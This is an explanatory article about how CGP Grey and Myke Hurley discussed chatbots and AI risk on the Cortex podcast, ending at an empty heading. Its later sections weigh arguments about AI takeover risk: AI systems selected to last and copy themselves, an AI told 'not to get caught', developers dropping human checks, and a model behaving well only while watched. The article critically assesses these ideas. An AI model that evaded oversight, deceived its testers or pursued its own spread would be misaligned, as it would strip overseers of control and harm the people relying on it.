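# CGP Grey and Myke Hurley on ChatGPT and large language models on the Cortex podcast

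## What is Cortex, and when have its hosts discussed chatbots?

Cortex is a podcast about working life. CGP Grey, who makes explanatory videos for YouTube, and Myke Hurley, a full-time podcaster, began it in June 2015 as a trial run of ten episodes, and it still comes out about once a month. They mostly discuss working for oneself, including which apps to use, how to plan a year, and how to type without injuring one's wrists. Since September 2022 they have also talked, infrequently, about artificial intelligence that makes pictures and text, and about chatbots, which let people converse with a large language model. ChatGPT is the best-known chatbot.

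Grey has always resisted letting the show follow the news. He said on Cortex in May 2025 that a podcast has to draw its material from the news, guests or the hosts' lives, and he thinks the best shows draw on the hosts' lives. Cortex therefore has only a few AI episodes, and each records the hosts' opinions at the time rather than forming part of a running commentary on new models.

Grey taught in schools before he made videos, and in January 2023 he still thought about ChatGPT partly as someone who once had piles of essays to mark. He had also come across early versions of self-teaching software at college. By 2022 he knew people who worked on language models, and he came back from a conference that September having seen unreleased ones. He found them alarming but said he could not describe them in much detail, so listeners cannot judge that part of his evidence.

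Hurley co-founded Relay, the network that publishes Cortex, in 2014. According to Amazon Music, he proposed Cortex after learning that Grey puts sleep on his calendar. He also hosts programmes about Apple, so he can't avoid AI news at work. When Apple announced its own AI features in 2024, he had to cover them. He said on Max Frequency (2026), a podcast about games and media, that he listens to two technology shows, *The Vergecast* and *Hard Fork*, largely to keep up with AI, because he sees headlines he doesn't understand and doesn't want to read posts on X about them.

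### "Humans Need Not Apply"

Grey's best-known statement on automation is *Humans Need Not Apply*, a fifteen-minute video released in August 2014, before the podcast began. In it, he repeatedly says that this time is different, rejecting the common reassurance that machines will create better jobs to replace the ones they destroy, as they always have. For centuries, he argues, new technology moved horses from one kind of work to another, until the car left them with no next job, and nothing guarantees people a better fate. Earlier machines replaced muscle, and people moved to mental work. Grey argues that once machines do mental work too, people will have no comparable work to move to.

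Grey starts with physical machines, above all self-driving vehicles, which he tried to rename "autos" so that the word would cover warehouse carts as well as cars. He then moves to software that does office work, "professional bots" for fields such as medicine, and finally "creative bots". Ten years later, in Cortex's *Is AI Still Doom?*, he explained that he had opened with physical machines because viewers can look at them. He said the part he cared about was the second half, which he had aimed at people who work on computers and assumed none of this applied to them. The argument depends on this half, because the comparison with horses breaks down if there remains some large class of mental work that people do better than machines, or that customers insist on having people do.

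Hurley was the kind of viewer Grey had in mind. He remembers watching the video in 2014 in the bedroom he was turning into a studio, and telling a friend that it was really good but that the machines would never take his job. Looking back, he calls this denial. Strangers at conferences still bring the video up with Grey, and they nearly always say it introduced them to the idea of technological unemployment, people losing work because machines can do it. Grey considers the video a success for that reason, though he concedes that self-driving cars have come far more slowly than he expected.

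### Language models and image generators

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it by having it repeatedly predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of writing. After each prediction, they adjust the program's internal numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely. To use the finished model, a person gives it a prompt, which is text containing instructions. The model produces a likely next word or part of a word, adds it to the text, and repeats this step until the answer is complete. Further training on sample conversations and people's ratings of its replies turns a program that merely continues text into one that answers questions. Predicting likely text is different from checking facts, and models sometimes present false statements as true. People commonly call this hallucination, though Grey would have preferred "confabulation".

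In *A Barometer of Twitter*, the January 2023 episode of Cortex, Grey accepted the description of ChatGPT as a producer of statistically likely text but thought it both oversold and undersold the technology. He complained that people use the description to dismiss ChatGPT, when much of human conversation also consists of giving the most probable reply.

An image generator, such as DALL-E or Stable Diffusion, also takes a written prompt but returns a picture. Developers train it on pictures paired with descriptions. The 2022 programs start from random visual noise and remove it in many small steps, each bringing the image closer to the prompt. The examples that first caught Grey's attention were stills of Kermit the Frog in the style of films such as *Blade Runner 2049* and *Spirited Away*.

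In January 2023, Hurley had trouble explaining why DALL-E filled him with dread but ChatGPT did not. The best explanation he could give was that an ordinary person could read a thousand articles and write something close to ChatGPT's work, but could look at a thousand paintings and still not paint like DALL-E. Grey thought Hurley was missing the economic point, that ChatGPT did the ordinary person's task in seconds.

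OpenAI, the company behind DALL-E, released its language model GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Five days after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it had a million users, in a post that Gernsbacher reproduces in *ChatGPT In the News*. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model that the hosts call "ChatGPT 4", in March 2023. Anthropic, a rival company, released its Claude 3 models in March 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June. Grey was using Claude by August 2024 and mentioned a new model without naming the version, probably Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

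### The episodes

The first AI conversation on Cortex is in episode 133, *The Ethics of AI Art* (September 2022). It begins more than an hour in, after long discussions of charity fundraising and YouTube's plans for podcasts, and is about AI-generated images. Grey said he could not think of another recent technology that had improved so fast, and that he would be terrified if he were a graphic designer. Hurley found the programs fascinating but thought they were a bad thing.

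Within about ten days of the previous episode, an image generator appeared that ran on an ordinary Mac. Soon afterwards, Meta and others announced programs that made short videos from a sentence. In October, in episode 134, *AI Art Will Make Marionettes Of Us All Before It Destroys The World*, Grey argued that image generators got the attention because anyone can see pictures, but that language models were the "much bigger deal".

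One of his two examples was a riddle from a research paper. In the riddle, a man looks at the most famous painting in a famous French museum, and the artist reminds him of a cartoon character from his childhood. The question is which country the object in the character's hand comes from. The model identified the painting as the *Mona Lisa*, the artist as Leonardo da Vinci, the character as the Ninja Turtle Leonardo, and the object as his katana, and so answered Japan. The chain of reasoning is impressive, but a single published success doesn't show how often such a model fails.

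In the other example, someone described seventeen locations and the connections between them to GPT-3 in words, and asked for the best route from one location to another. Here Grey did give a success rate, saying that GPT-3 found the best route or something near it about half the time. He introduced this as the travelling salesman problem, but that problem asks for the shortest trip through every city on a list, which is notoriously hard. Ordinary software can find the best route between two points on a small map almost instantly. It is still surprising that a program trained on text, with no route-finding built in, could do this at all.

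Both conversations took place before ChatGPT existed. When Hurley pointed this out in August 2024, Grey at first refused to believe him.

Episode 137, dated 19 January 2023, is the first in which the hosts had used ChatGPT themselves. They tried it on school presentations and a story about coffee beans, among other things. Over the next year and a half, no title between episodes 137 and 158 names GPT-4, a chatbot or AI in general, according to PodSearch's *Cortex* index, which lists every title up to number 178. Hurley nevertheless said in August 2024 that AI had come up a lot in the previous two years, and Grey reminded listeners that they had heard him complain about ChatGPT's prose style. But the two had hardly discussed AI properly, even in private, and Grey said he had no idea what Hurley now thought about it.

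They returned to the subject in episode 158, which Cortex released on 23 August 2024 to mark ten years of *Humans Need Not Apply*. The ninety-minute episode is the fullest account of what each man thought after using the chatbots for some time. A smaller entry followed on 19 November 2024 in episode 161, where Grey discussed why the message suggestions in Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, felt "anti-human" to him, according to the summary in Podurama's *Cortex* listing.

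### Why they kept away from it

Grey and Hurley avoided the subject on Cortex between January 2023 and August 2024, and both said so when they returned to it. "I still feel exhausted by those two episodes," Grey said of their 2022 discussions. Hurley called the episodes an albatross. Listeners kept quoting them at him online and were still leaving comments on YouTube. Although Hurley prides himself on preparing for every recording, he could not bring himself to listen to them again.

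Grey had other reasons besides the audience's reaction. He had been reading several digests of AI news but gave them up some months before the recording, because the pace of change had become overwhelming and, in his word, "ominous". He was also shut away working on a long video. He had always meant to return to the subject with links and checked facts, but on the morning of the recording he couldn't make himself do that preparation. His opinions in episode 158 are considered, but he was describing papers and experiments from memory, after months of not keeping up.

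Grey almost never discusses politics in public because he thinks the sides have already formed and no real discussion is possible. He saw the same thing happening with AI, but faster. It seemed to him that people based their position on AI on their existing worldview. Hurley, who has talked about politics on air, said the responses to AI were more political than those to anything else he had discussed. Sometimes a single remark of his annoyed opposing sides equally.

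They differed a little over how settled these camps were. Hurley thought people were still working out what they felt. He said the divisions matched no other demographic he knew of, and that his friends and colleagues had moved far apart within the previous six months. Grey agreed that the boundaries were shifting, but repeated that a subject feels like politics when every team most dislikes the people who belong to none, so anyone who mixes opinions from different sides angers everybody. Both were generalising from the people who write to podcasters, who presumably have the strongest feelings. Still, their account is a convincing enough explanation of why they went quiet on the subject. They had even put a conversation about self-driving cars in the show's paid edition because the topic was contentious.

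Hurley responded by asking that people be allowed to change their minds. What he had said in 2022 no longer mattered much to him, because he had formed those views before ChatGPT, "the thing that changed everything." He compared clinging to them to being a Tyrannosaurus sure of living forever just before the asteroid. He added that he was not asking anyone to come round to AI, and that he wanted people to feel free to dislike it more as well, as some might when they learned more. He said his own opinions had become harsher in some ways and milder in others.

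### Since 2025

Grey and Hurley returned to the subject for a few minutes in episode 167, the tenth-anniversary show of 29 May 2025. Grey had come to remember the 2022 episodes more fondly and named them among his favourites. He liked hearing Hurley revise an opinion in public, when the internet rewards people for doubling down, and described himself as the one "with the static opinion". Hurley said he still disliked art made with AI but had grown very interested in AI that assists people, and that he could live with being called a hypocrite.

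In the same episode Hurley announced that Grey was taking a sabbatical and would return later. Hurley has continued the show by interviewing other people about how they work, starting with the YouTuber Austin Evans on 24 June 2025. Relay's *Cortex* page lists a guest for every episode from then until February 2026, and PodSearch's index lists two more. Play Podcasts lists Steph Ango, who runs the company behind the note-taking app Obsidian, as the guest in May 2026. radio.at lists Hurley with a guest in each of episodes 181 to 185, from July to 16 November 2026. Grey appears in none of these entries, although the show's description still names him as a host.

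Some of the guests cover AI for a living, and David Pierce of *The Verge* described how he reviewed the Humane AI Pin, a wearable AI device. The published summaries are otherwise about workflows. The latest extended comments found from Grey and Hurley on chatbots are from 2024.

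## What have Grey and Hurley used chatbots for, and how good did they find them?

Between ChatGPT's release and August 2024, Grey went from asking chatbots for silly stories to asking them about his health. Hurley mostly wanted help with things he had already written or collected. Neither ran a proper test, and some of their claims are much easier to check than others. Newer models have long since replaced all the ones they tried.

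### Before ChatGPT

In October 2022 Grey was still relying on other people's results with language models. In *AI Art Will Make Marionettes Of Us All Before It Destroys The World*, he read out the *Mona Lisa* riddle from a paper he had already discussed because it showed a model explaining jokes. He had missed the riddle until a listener pointed it out.

The riddle leads from the painting to a Ninja Turtle's sword, and so to Japan. It is deliberately vague and leaves out the man's age, which would help to identify the cartoon. Grey was most impressed by the jump from the painter to the cartoon, because they share only the name Leonardo. Hurley didn't solve the riddle himself. He had forgotten who painted the *Mona Lisa*, and he thought the turtle carried something like a kendo stick. It bothered him that he recognized some of this when he heard it, and that the machine hadn't had to struggle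 to remember it.

The model's reasoning was a bit messier than its answer. It gave the turtle's name as Leonardo da Vinci, and before it got to the sword, it mentioned that Leonardo came from Italy, which would have been the wrong answer if it had stopped there.

The other example was GPT-3's route-finding, which Grey called the most striking thing he had found in language models. The prompt listed the connections between numbered locations, for instance that location one led to seven and thirteen, then asked for the best path from location three to location eight.

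A person can solve this with a pencil by marking every location one step from the start, then every unmarked location one step from those, and so on until location eight is marked. This gives the route with the fewest steps, and no location needs marking twice. Grey had confused this with the travelling salesman problem, in which seventeen stops all connected to each other allow more than ten trillion round trips (16 × 15 × 14 and so on down to 1, divided by two because direction doesn't matter). Good software avoids checking them all.

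Grey concluded that GPT-3 had somehow picked up the concept of locations and connections from reading text. He may be right, but a success rate of about half is weak evidence unless we know how often guessing would work, and a network with few connections may have few sensible routes to guess from. Later language models did clearly better than guessing on simple problems of this kind, but they had more trouble with larger networks.

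When Hurley asked whether the unreleased systems Grey had seen could write fiction, Grey said that was the sort of thing he meant. He compared them to public projects that could keep a text adventure going indefinitely, describing each room and offering the player choices. He also mentioned programs that wrote code from a description in plain English. About six weeks later, listeners could ask ChatGPT for both stories and code.

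### Trying ChatGPT

Grey told Hurley on Cortex in January 2023 that he was staying with his parents the day ChatGPT came out, so he showed it to them. His father was soon typing in ideas for films, such as Indiana Jones preventing a diamond heist, and reading the scripts ChatGPT wrote. His father was enthralled and couldn't believe it would just write the film he had wanted to write.

Grey's own favourite, also from that first day, was a fairy tale he got by asking for a fictional story about coffee beans. Its characters are a boastful robusta, a delicate arabica, a fickle mocha and a cheerful espresso with a temper. Evil scientists combine them into a "Frankenbean", which turns on its creators and rampages through the land until the robusta defeats it with his high caffeine content.

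Hurley thought the story was great apart from the ending. He was right, because the hero wins with caffeine, and the story has already given the monster a robusta's caffeine. The story also wrongly treats espresso as a kind of bean. But Grey had typed only a few words, and he thought the result could pass as an illustrated children's book. He saw it as an example of a program making something new from existing things, even if the result wasn't amazingly creative.

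He couldn't get anything as good out of ChatGPT afterwards. He believed OpenAI had been unprepared when everyone on the internet tried to break its program at once, and had hurriedly added restrictions that made the answers more formulaic. He told listeners that any version they tried now would almost certainly be less interesting than the one he had used at launch.

Grey's experience doesn't show that ChatGPT's writing got worse, though OpenAI may well have tightened the rules. ChatGPT's answers are partly random, so the same prompt can produce both good and dull stories. Grey compared his best result from a very exciting day with whatever he got later. He didn't describe rerunning the coffee-bean prompt several times, which would have been a fairer comparison.

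ChatGPT did less well in Hurley's experiment. He asked it to write a cold open, the conversation before the theme music, which on Cortex has often been about microphone trouble. In his early attempts, ChatGPT kept writing about brains, presumably because of the show's name. He then brought three scripts to the recording, and he and Grey performed them.

The first was bland, and in it Hurley had the broken microphone. He said this never happens to him, which Grey didn't accept. The second included stage directions for Grey to be frustrated and Hurley to be calm, then introduced an episode about neural networks. For the third, Hurley added to the prompt that the hosts have microphone issues as always and say "levels, levels" at the end. He thought that one was the best, though he had supplied the joke himself.

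Grey still found it a little generic. He thought this was because ChatGPT had very little information about the two of them, and said it did much better with celebrities and politicians, whose speech is common in its training text. He was more interested in how coherent the scripts were, with each character answering the other. In his experience, GPT-3 only responded to the previous sentence. That slightly understates what GPT-3 could do, since it could use a few pages of earlier text if someone supplied them. ChatGPT included the earlier text automatically.

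### Homework

Grey first wanted to try ChatGPT on schoolwork. His example was a book report on how the themes of *Lord of the Flies* relate to modern German politics, written as though by a tenth-grader in Germany. He said ChatGPT would write a very good seven-paragraph essay on something like that, and that a student could tell it not to make the essay too good.

His father had come up with a better test, a fourth-grader's class presentation about an insect. Hurley tried it with grasshoppers while they were recording, but Grey couldn't because ChatGPT was at capacity. Hurley's script opened with "Hi everyone!" and called grasshoppers really cool bugs. The child's favourite part was that the young look like mini grasshoppers when they hatch. Both men thought this was exactly how a child would talk, but they weren't sure the claim about the young was true, and wondered if they might be larvae.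 ChatGPT was right, as newly hatched grasshoppers look much like small adults without wings.

Grey's first reaction to chatbots was that they were "the death of homework", though he didn't mean every kind of thinking work. He argued that a teacher with two or three hundred essays to mark wants them all to look the same, and that schools teach the five-paragraph essay because it is easy to mark, not because it persuades anyone. A student who does something unusual risks being punished for it. A program that produces competent, predictable prose is therefore close to perfect for the job, even if it isn't a good writer. Grey guessed that ChatGPT could do 80% of the work in seconds, leaving the student an hour of tidying up instead of many hours of writing.

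Hurley could see ChatGPT working for homework for much the same reason, since he imagined most children's essays read alike. He was less impressed by people posting its answers as proof that it would transform marketing. He thought those answers read as if someone had put the question into Google and pasted in what came up.

### Looking things up

Grey was surprised when people who worked on language models told him they no longer used Google and asked their own models instead. He wasn't ready to do that with ChatGPT, but he found it useful when he didn't know what to search for. He could describe a situation, ask for the words that described it, and then put those words into Google. He thought this was how people would like search engines to work, like "a very knowledgeable reference librarian".

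This is a sensible use for a program that makes things up, because the user can tell a suggestion is bad as soon as the search turns up nothing relevant. Grey was less convincing when he explained why ChatGPT seemed ignorant of recent events. He was sure it had full information about the current world and that OpenAI was hiding this from the public. The simpler explanation is that its training text stopped in 2021. People could trick it into talking about later events, but a language model will readily produce plausible text about things it has no information on.

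Grey had fun with ChatGPT on launch day, but he also thought releasing it felt reckless. He was most alarmed that people could get it to write correct code for Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers over the internet. He didn't want an AI system to know how to do that. At the time, ChatGPT could only write such code, and a person had to copy it somewhere else to run it, so the immediate danger was smaller than his reaction suggests. Companies have since built models that run code themselves, which is much closer to what he was worried about.

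### What changed with Claude

On Cortex in August 2024, Grey described "ChatGPT 3" as barely intelligent, which he used to notice whenever he switched to it by accident. He found "ChatGPT 4" very useful for certain kinds of problems, but he didn't care about its opinion on anything. Its summaries seemed to him full of content but somehow empty of meaning, like food with no nutritional value.

Claude was the first model whose opinion Grey wanted, and he had started asking it what it thought when he was choosing between options. *Humans Need Not Apply* had briefly mentioned people having a doctor on their phone, and in 2024 Grey had consulted Claude about several serious medical matters. He said he didn't accept everything it told him, but he thought its view was worth having, while ChatGPT's was close but not quite there. He didn't say what he had asked or whether a doctor later agreed, so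 his account is very little evidence of whether he was right to trust Claude as much as he evidently did.

He could judge some of Claude's other advice for himself. He often told it where he was and asked for a beautiful drive of about three hours. He said it was surprisingly good at this and that he could talk to it about what he was looking for, whereas ChatGPT seemed to be reproducing travel blogs.

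The most convincing comparison is about code, because ChatGPT and Claude had much the same job and it's usually obvious when an automation doesn't work. Grey had been using ChatGPT to help improve a collection of small automations on his computer, but he had to stop when they became too complicated for it to follow. Claude had no trouble with them, so he went back to adding to them. Grey said he couldn't have done any of this without being able to read and write a little Python, the programming language involved, but he didn't expect that to remain true for long.

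Grey attributed the difference to Claude's model being a little better and a little bigger. He was guessing about the size, because Anthropic hadn't published it. He still didn't think Claude was great for writing, the part of his job where he might have had most use for it.

### Hurley's broken links

Hurley had also used Claude, and he agreed that the chatbots were all really good, but he thought they gave themselves away quite easily. A few days before the August recording, he was preparing a segment on how Apple had changed in ten years for *Upgrade*, another of his podcasts. He asked ChatGPT what Apple was doing in 2014 and told it to include links to articles.

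ChatGPT returned a useful list and links that looked fine, but none of the links worked. Each contained two characters that ChatGPT had made up, usually in the date. Hurley discovered this by searching for each article by its title and comparing the real address with the one ChatGPT had given him.

If ChatGPT was writing the addresses from memory, this is a natural mistake. Much of a news article's address is often just the headline with hyphens, which a model can reconstruct, but the address can also include the exact publication date, which a model can't work out from the headline. If it fills in a plausible but wrong date, the link doesn't work. The list still saved Hurley some work, but it left him less inclined to trust a chatbot with anything important.

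Hurley was interested in software that could work on material he gave it. He wanted to put in his own information and get things back out of it, or have it check the grammar or improve the wording of a paragraph he had written. When Grey described asking Claude for second opinions, Hurley said this was the same sort of thing, because Grey was giving it something and getting something back, and Grey agreed. Hurley's request for Apple articles was different because he had given ChatGPT only a question to work on.

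### Apple's suggested replies

Apple Intelligence's suggested replies drew complaints in Cortex's *I Fight Prime Numbers* (2024). The feature ought to have suited Hurley better, since it was built into the phone that already held his messages. The show notes record that Grey found the suggestions "anti-human". Another complaint, probably from Hurley, was that the phone missed what he thought was a simple pattern. His mum messages him every day to say how she is, and he usually replies that he's all good and adds an emoji. His phone kept suggesting "Sounds great!" and "Ha ha, I'm good!", neither of which he had ever sent her.

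He suspected that no large language model was behind the suggestions. iPhones had offered canned replies for years, and his theory was that Apple had kept the old system and added the glow that marks its AI features. He may have been right, but the bad suggestions don't prove it, because a language model that saw only his mum's latest message, and none of his earlier answers, could easily have produced the same replies.

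## Why does Grey expect the technology to end badly?

In *AI Art Will Make Marionettes Of Us All* (October 2022), Grey told Hurley that he expected AI to do its damage in three phases. It would first pollute public information, then wreck the economy, and finally it could drive humanity extinct. When Grey asked how crazy this sounded, Hurley said it didn't sound crazy, and that this was why he didn't like it.

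By August 2024 Grey was making a more abstract argument that compared AI systems to germs. It is closely related to his earlier argument, which was already about things that spread.

### Cheap persuasion

Grey was partly answering his listeners. In the previous episode he had worried about image generators faking pictures of the Moon landing, and listeners had pointed out that Photoshop could already do that. He thought the criticism was fair, but argued that someone who fakes evidence in Photoshop has to learn the program and work on every picture, whereas AI makes misleading pictures and text so easy to make that people will produce them on a scale nobody can imagine.

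Grey then compared the spread of AI-made text to A/B testing, in which web companies show different versions of a page to different visitors and keep whichever gets the better response. He expected the same thing to happen to AI-made text with nobody running the test. If bots post thousands of slightly different versions of a claim, people will repeat the ones they find convincing and ignore the rest, so the convincing versions will spread. This can happen without anyone lying or choosing which version wins, and the truth of the claim matters only if it helps to convince people.

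Grey has an old theory of memes, which he also calls thought germs. He said on Cortex in August 2024 that ideas compete on how well they spread and how easily they stay in the mind. He thought people had become harder to deal with because the internet had put everyone's ideas into one enormous competition.

People can read only so much, so a million extra posts change nothing if no one sees them. Grey's theory therefore depends on whether the software that decides what people see picks out the convincing posts, and this step needs more support than he gave it. He did have social media in mind, and thought it had already driven some people a bit crazy just by selecting from what human beings had made.

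He had also started trying to read and watch only things he knew a person had made, but he had recently watched *Obi-Wan Kenobi* without realising that AI had produced Darth Vader's voice.

### The video feeds

In one easily checked prediction, the hosts imagined connecting Twitter's algorithm to a program that writes text, so that every refresh would bring more nonsense. Grey said something very like it would happen. They then decided that the most likely version was video. An app such as TikTok would generate a new twenty- or thirty-second clip at each refresh and keep making whatever held that viewer's attention.

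It took about three years. In September, Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) announced a feed made up entirely of AI videos that would become more personalized over time. OpenAI released its own app, Sora, at the end of that month. Sora passed a million downloads in about a week and a half and was the top free app on Apple's App Store for a time, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026).

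Sora also let people do what Grey had described in 2022 as making a marionette of someone. Critics objected to fake videos of celebrities, living and dead, and OpenAI stopped users from making them without express consent. MacRumors thought the restrictions reduced interest in the app. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, and the app and website shut on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

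Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) gave another reason for the closure. Sora was using a lot of computing power, which the leading AI companies were short of, and OpenAI wanted to concentrate on products for businesses. This weakens Grey's argument about cost, at least for video. A clip cost the user almost nothing but cost OpenAI enough to matter, although text is much cheaper to produce.

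Vibes has lasted longer. Meta began testing it as a separate app in Brazil and Mexico in early 2026, citing "strong early traction", as Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed* reported with little enthusiasm. In August 2026 Meta still had a help page explaining how to remix other people's clips. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* calls Vibes "genuinely compelling", describes soon tiring of Sora, and argues that Meta understood that most people want to watch videos and very few want to make them.

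Companies did build these feeds, as the hosts predicted, but the hosts were wrong if they thought every one would be irresistible. The apps also differed from their prediction because people still typed the prompts, while the software chose which results to show. The hosts imagined software that would also write the prompts and could make more of whatever had worked a moment ago.

A feed in which every clip is AI-made is also unlikely to fool viewers, because they know what they are watching. The clips become more of a problem when people share them outside the feed, and Meta let people post them to Instagram and Facebook from the start.

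### Does persuasion cost accuracy?

A study of political conversations provides better evidence on the first phase. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with almost 77,000 adults in the UK. The researchers told 19 language models to move people towards a given position on one of 707 political issues. They measured how far participants agreed with statements about the issue before and after the conversation, and compared them with a control group that nobody had tried to persuade.

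One of their methods resembled Grey's accidental A/B test but was deliberate. They trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot produced at least twelve possible replies, and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This increased the effect of the freely available models by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. People can run many models of that size on a laptop, which supports Grey's worry about scale.

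Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to provide facts and evidence, and less so when told to use storytelling, appeal to the listener's moral values, or just be as persuasive as they could. When told to provide facts, a later version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten otherwise. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, probably because a model trying to supply more facts runs out of good ones.

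Grey said only that ideas don't spread because they are true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that making a model more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. However, they didn't measure whether anyone repeated the claims, and in Grey's theory the danger comes from ideas spreading. They also paid people to take part, whereas people on social media can scroll past.

Talking to a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, so the posts Grey had in mind are probably less persuasive than chatbots. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect. Giving the models personal information about the participants added less than one percentage point to the effect, so a feed that learns what keeps someone watching may not get much better at changing their mind.

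### From the economy to extinction

Grey said less about the second and third phases. He knew of companies that planned to automate simple knowledge work and then move up to harder jobs. He also rejected the argument that there will always be work because people will always want more things. He thought that once AI could replace most human work, it would be getting close to the kinds of things that can cause extinction. He didn't explain how, and thought the subject might be too heavy for that day.

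Both phases depend on AI continuing to improve. Grey hoped it was on an S-curve, improving quickly at first and then levelling off as the remaining problems proved harder. The researchers he asked, whom he described as some of the top people in the world but did not name, were very concerned. Almost all of them told him that exponential growth had barely begun, because they could still try the first improvement they thought of and find that it helped.

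Their answer is good evidence that easy improvements remained in 2022. It doesn't rule out an S-curve, which also begins with easy improvements. But Grey saw no levelling off over the next two years, and in August 2024 he called the recent progress in software "terrifyingly fast".

### "Just a tool"

In the August 2024 episode, Grey said the view that bothered him most was that AI is a tool like any other. People who hold it tell him a chatbot is just like a steam engine, a calculator or a better spell checker. He thinks they aren't taking the technology seriously.

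His first piece of evidence was the hidden prompts that companies give their chatbots, which users sometimes extract. Grey said many of these prompts tell the model that it has no sense of self or opinions and must not refer to itself in the first person. He found this unnerving even if the model really has no self, because nobody has to tell a factory that it isn't alive.

The prompts probably have a less alarming explanation. Language models learn from human writing, in which people often say what they think and feel, so a model will tend to do the same unless its developer discourages it. A company may also not want its customers to believe they are talking to a person. Grey is right that nobody needs to write such prompts for a calculator, but they are weak evidence of what goes on inside a model.

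He then said that Anthropic had set up two copies of Claude to talk to each other and told them that a human would be watching. In his account, one copy seemed to have a kind of mental breakdown, and the other begged the human to turn it off because it was suffering.

Grey was summarising from memory and may have credited the wrong people. His description fits the Infinite Backrooms at least as well. Andy Ayrey, who was not at Anthropic, started that project in the spring of 2024. He left two copies of Claude 3 Opus talking to each other and told them they could stop and call for a human if the conversation became too intense.

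Anthropic did publish an experiment of this kind in May 2025, in the safety document it released with Claude Opus 4. The results were about as odd as Grey's story, but much more cheerful. When two copies of the model talked with no particular task, the conversation nearly always turned to consciousness. They usually went on to thank each other profusely and discuss spiritual matters, and many of the conversations ended in emojis or silence.

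Anthropic used different models and instructions, so its results don't show that Grey's version never happened. In both cases two copies were replying to each other, which probably let a slight tendency towards gloom or bliss build up over many turns. How such a conversation ends is poor evidence of what a model feels, if it feels anything.

### Germs and programs

Grey enjoys discussing whether AI is alive or thinking, but he called the question "a pure distraction" from deciding what to do. He then compared AI to a biological weapon, which, unlike a nuclear bomb, can escape and change in ways its makers didn't expect. People worried about AI often compare it to nuclear weapons, and Grey thought the film *Oppenheimer* might have doomed everyone by making that comparison popular. Hurley thought the biological analogy was fantastic.

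History supports at least half of it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Anthrax hardly ever passes between people, though, so the outbreak ended without the germ evolving into something new. Grey's own example was smallpox, which does spread from person to person. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A thing doesn't have to think in order to compete. Smallpox germs compete for space in human bodies, and nobody asks what they are thinking.
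2. When things compete for resources, the ones that are better at lasting and spreading become more common. No one has to intend it.
3. People are now creating these conditions for computer programs that act partly or wholly on their own.
4. There will therefore be pressure on such programs to last, copy themselves and pursue whatever goals they have, and they will do things that nobody directed them to do.

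The first two premises are sound. The third is harder to judge, because evolution by natural selection needs more than competition. It needs things that make copies of themselves, copies that differ, and differences that affect which ones get copied again. Software is easy to copy, AI models differ, and companies and customers drop the ones they don't like. But a smallpox virus gets copied by infecting a cell, while a chatbot normally gets copied when a company decides to run it on more computers. The company also decides what the next model will be like.

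Dan Hendrycks, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, tried to answer this objection in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He agrees that humans build AI systems and oversee their development, but argues that competition will still decide which systems people copy. In his example, one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will generally do better, and rivals will copy it. He also argues that companies will remove human checks that seem to slow things down once nobody has had to correct anything for months or years.

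Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, meaning that they will extend their own influence with little regard for people. He says this scenario is far from certain, and unlike Grey he suggests some remedies, including limits on what AI systems may do and institutions that encourage cooperation. His argument is more convincing than Grey's because the selection he describes happens when ordinary businesses buy what works, and doesn't require programs that escape and breed.

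The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They accept that AI development may count as natural selection in a minimal sense, but think it is closer to domestication. People bred dogs to be useful and manageable, and developers can likewise select for obedience, even in a ruthless market. But they agree that AI systems could become very dangerous if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

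This seems right, but things that last and spread don't have to be bad for people. Wheat has spread across much of the planet because it feeds us. The hosts' joke about getting smallpox to improve their spreadsheets is a fair objection to the analogy, because people keep AI systems for that sort of work.

But domestication depends on breeders seeing what they are choosing. A farmer soon finds out which dogs bite, but a developer can select only for how a model behaves in training and tests, so a model that behaves well only when someone is checking could pass. Grey believes nobody can ever be certain what a model is doing internally, which would make this problem worse. Customers may also choose products that are bad for them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which repeats much of Hendrycks's argument, describes competition between products as "survival of the most addictive".

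Grey has therefore identified a real pressure, but he doesn't say how strong it is compared with developers' efforts to control what they make. His argument would be much stronger for programs that could obtain their own computers and copy themselves onto them. Hendrycks's version better fits chatbots that run on a company's machines until the company replaces them, as chatbots did in 2024.

### Two minds about the future

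When Hurley asked whether he still thought the technology meant doom, Grey said he was divided. Part of him expects technology to keep advancing as it always has, only faster. He pointed out that a caveman lighting the first fire could have made the same prediction and been right.

The other half, which he considers the serious one, thinks humanity is approaching a boundary beyond which it is "pointless to even plan or think". He didn't say when we would reach it. In 2014 he had made predictions by imagining more of what already existed. By 2024 he expected more of the same soon and something different later, with very little confidence about what that would be. He knew that people always think they live in special times, and he agreed when Hurley added that all times are unprecedented, but he still thought this time was different.

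In practice he seems to live mostly by the first half, since he was then many months into making a single video.

Grey can say without contradiction that nobody can see past the boundary and that what lies there is probably bad. He compared it to a roulette wheel on which almost all the outcomes are "extraordinarily bad for the human species". A gambler can't predict the next spin but can still know the odds by counting the pockets on the wheel. Grey can't count the pockets on his, and the selection argument, his main reason for thinking most of them are bad, doesn't provide a count.

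## Where do Hurley and Grey disagree, and what has happened since?

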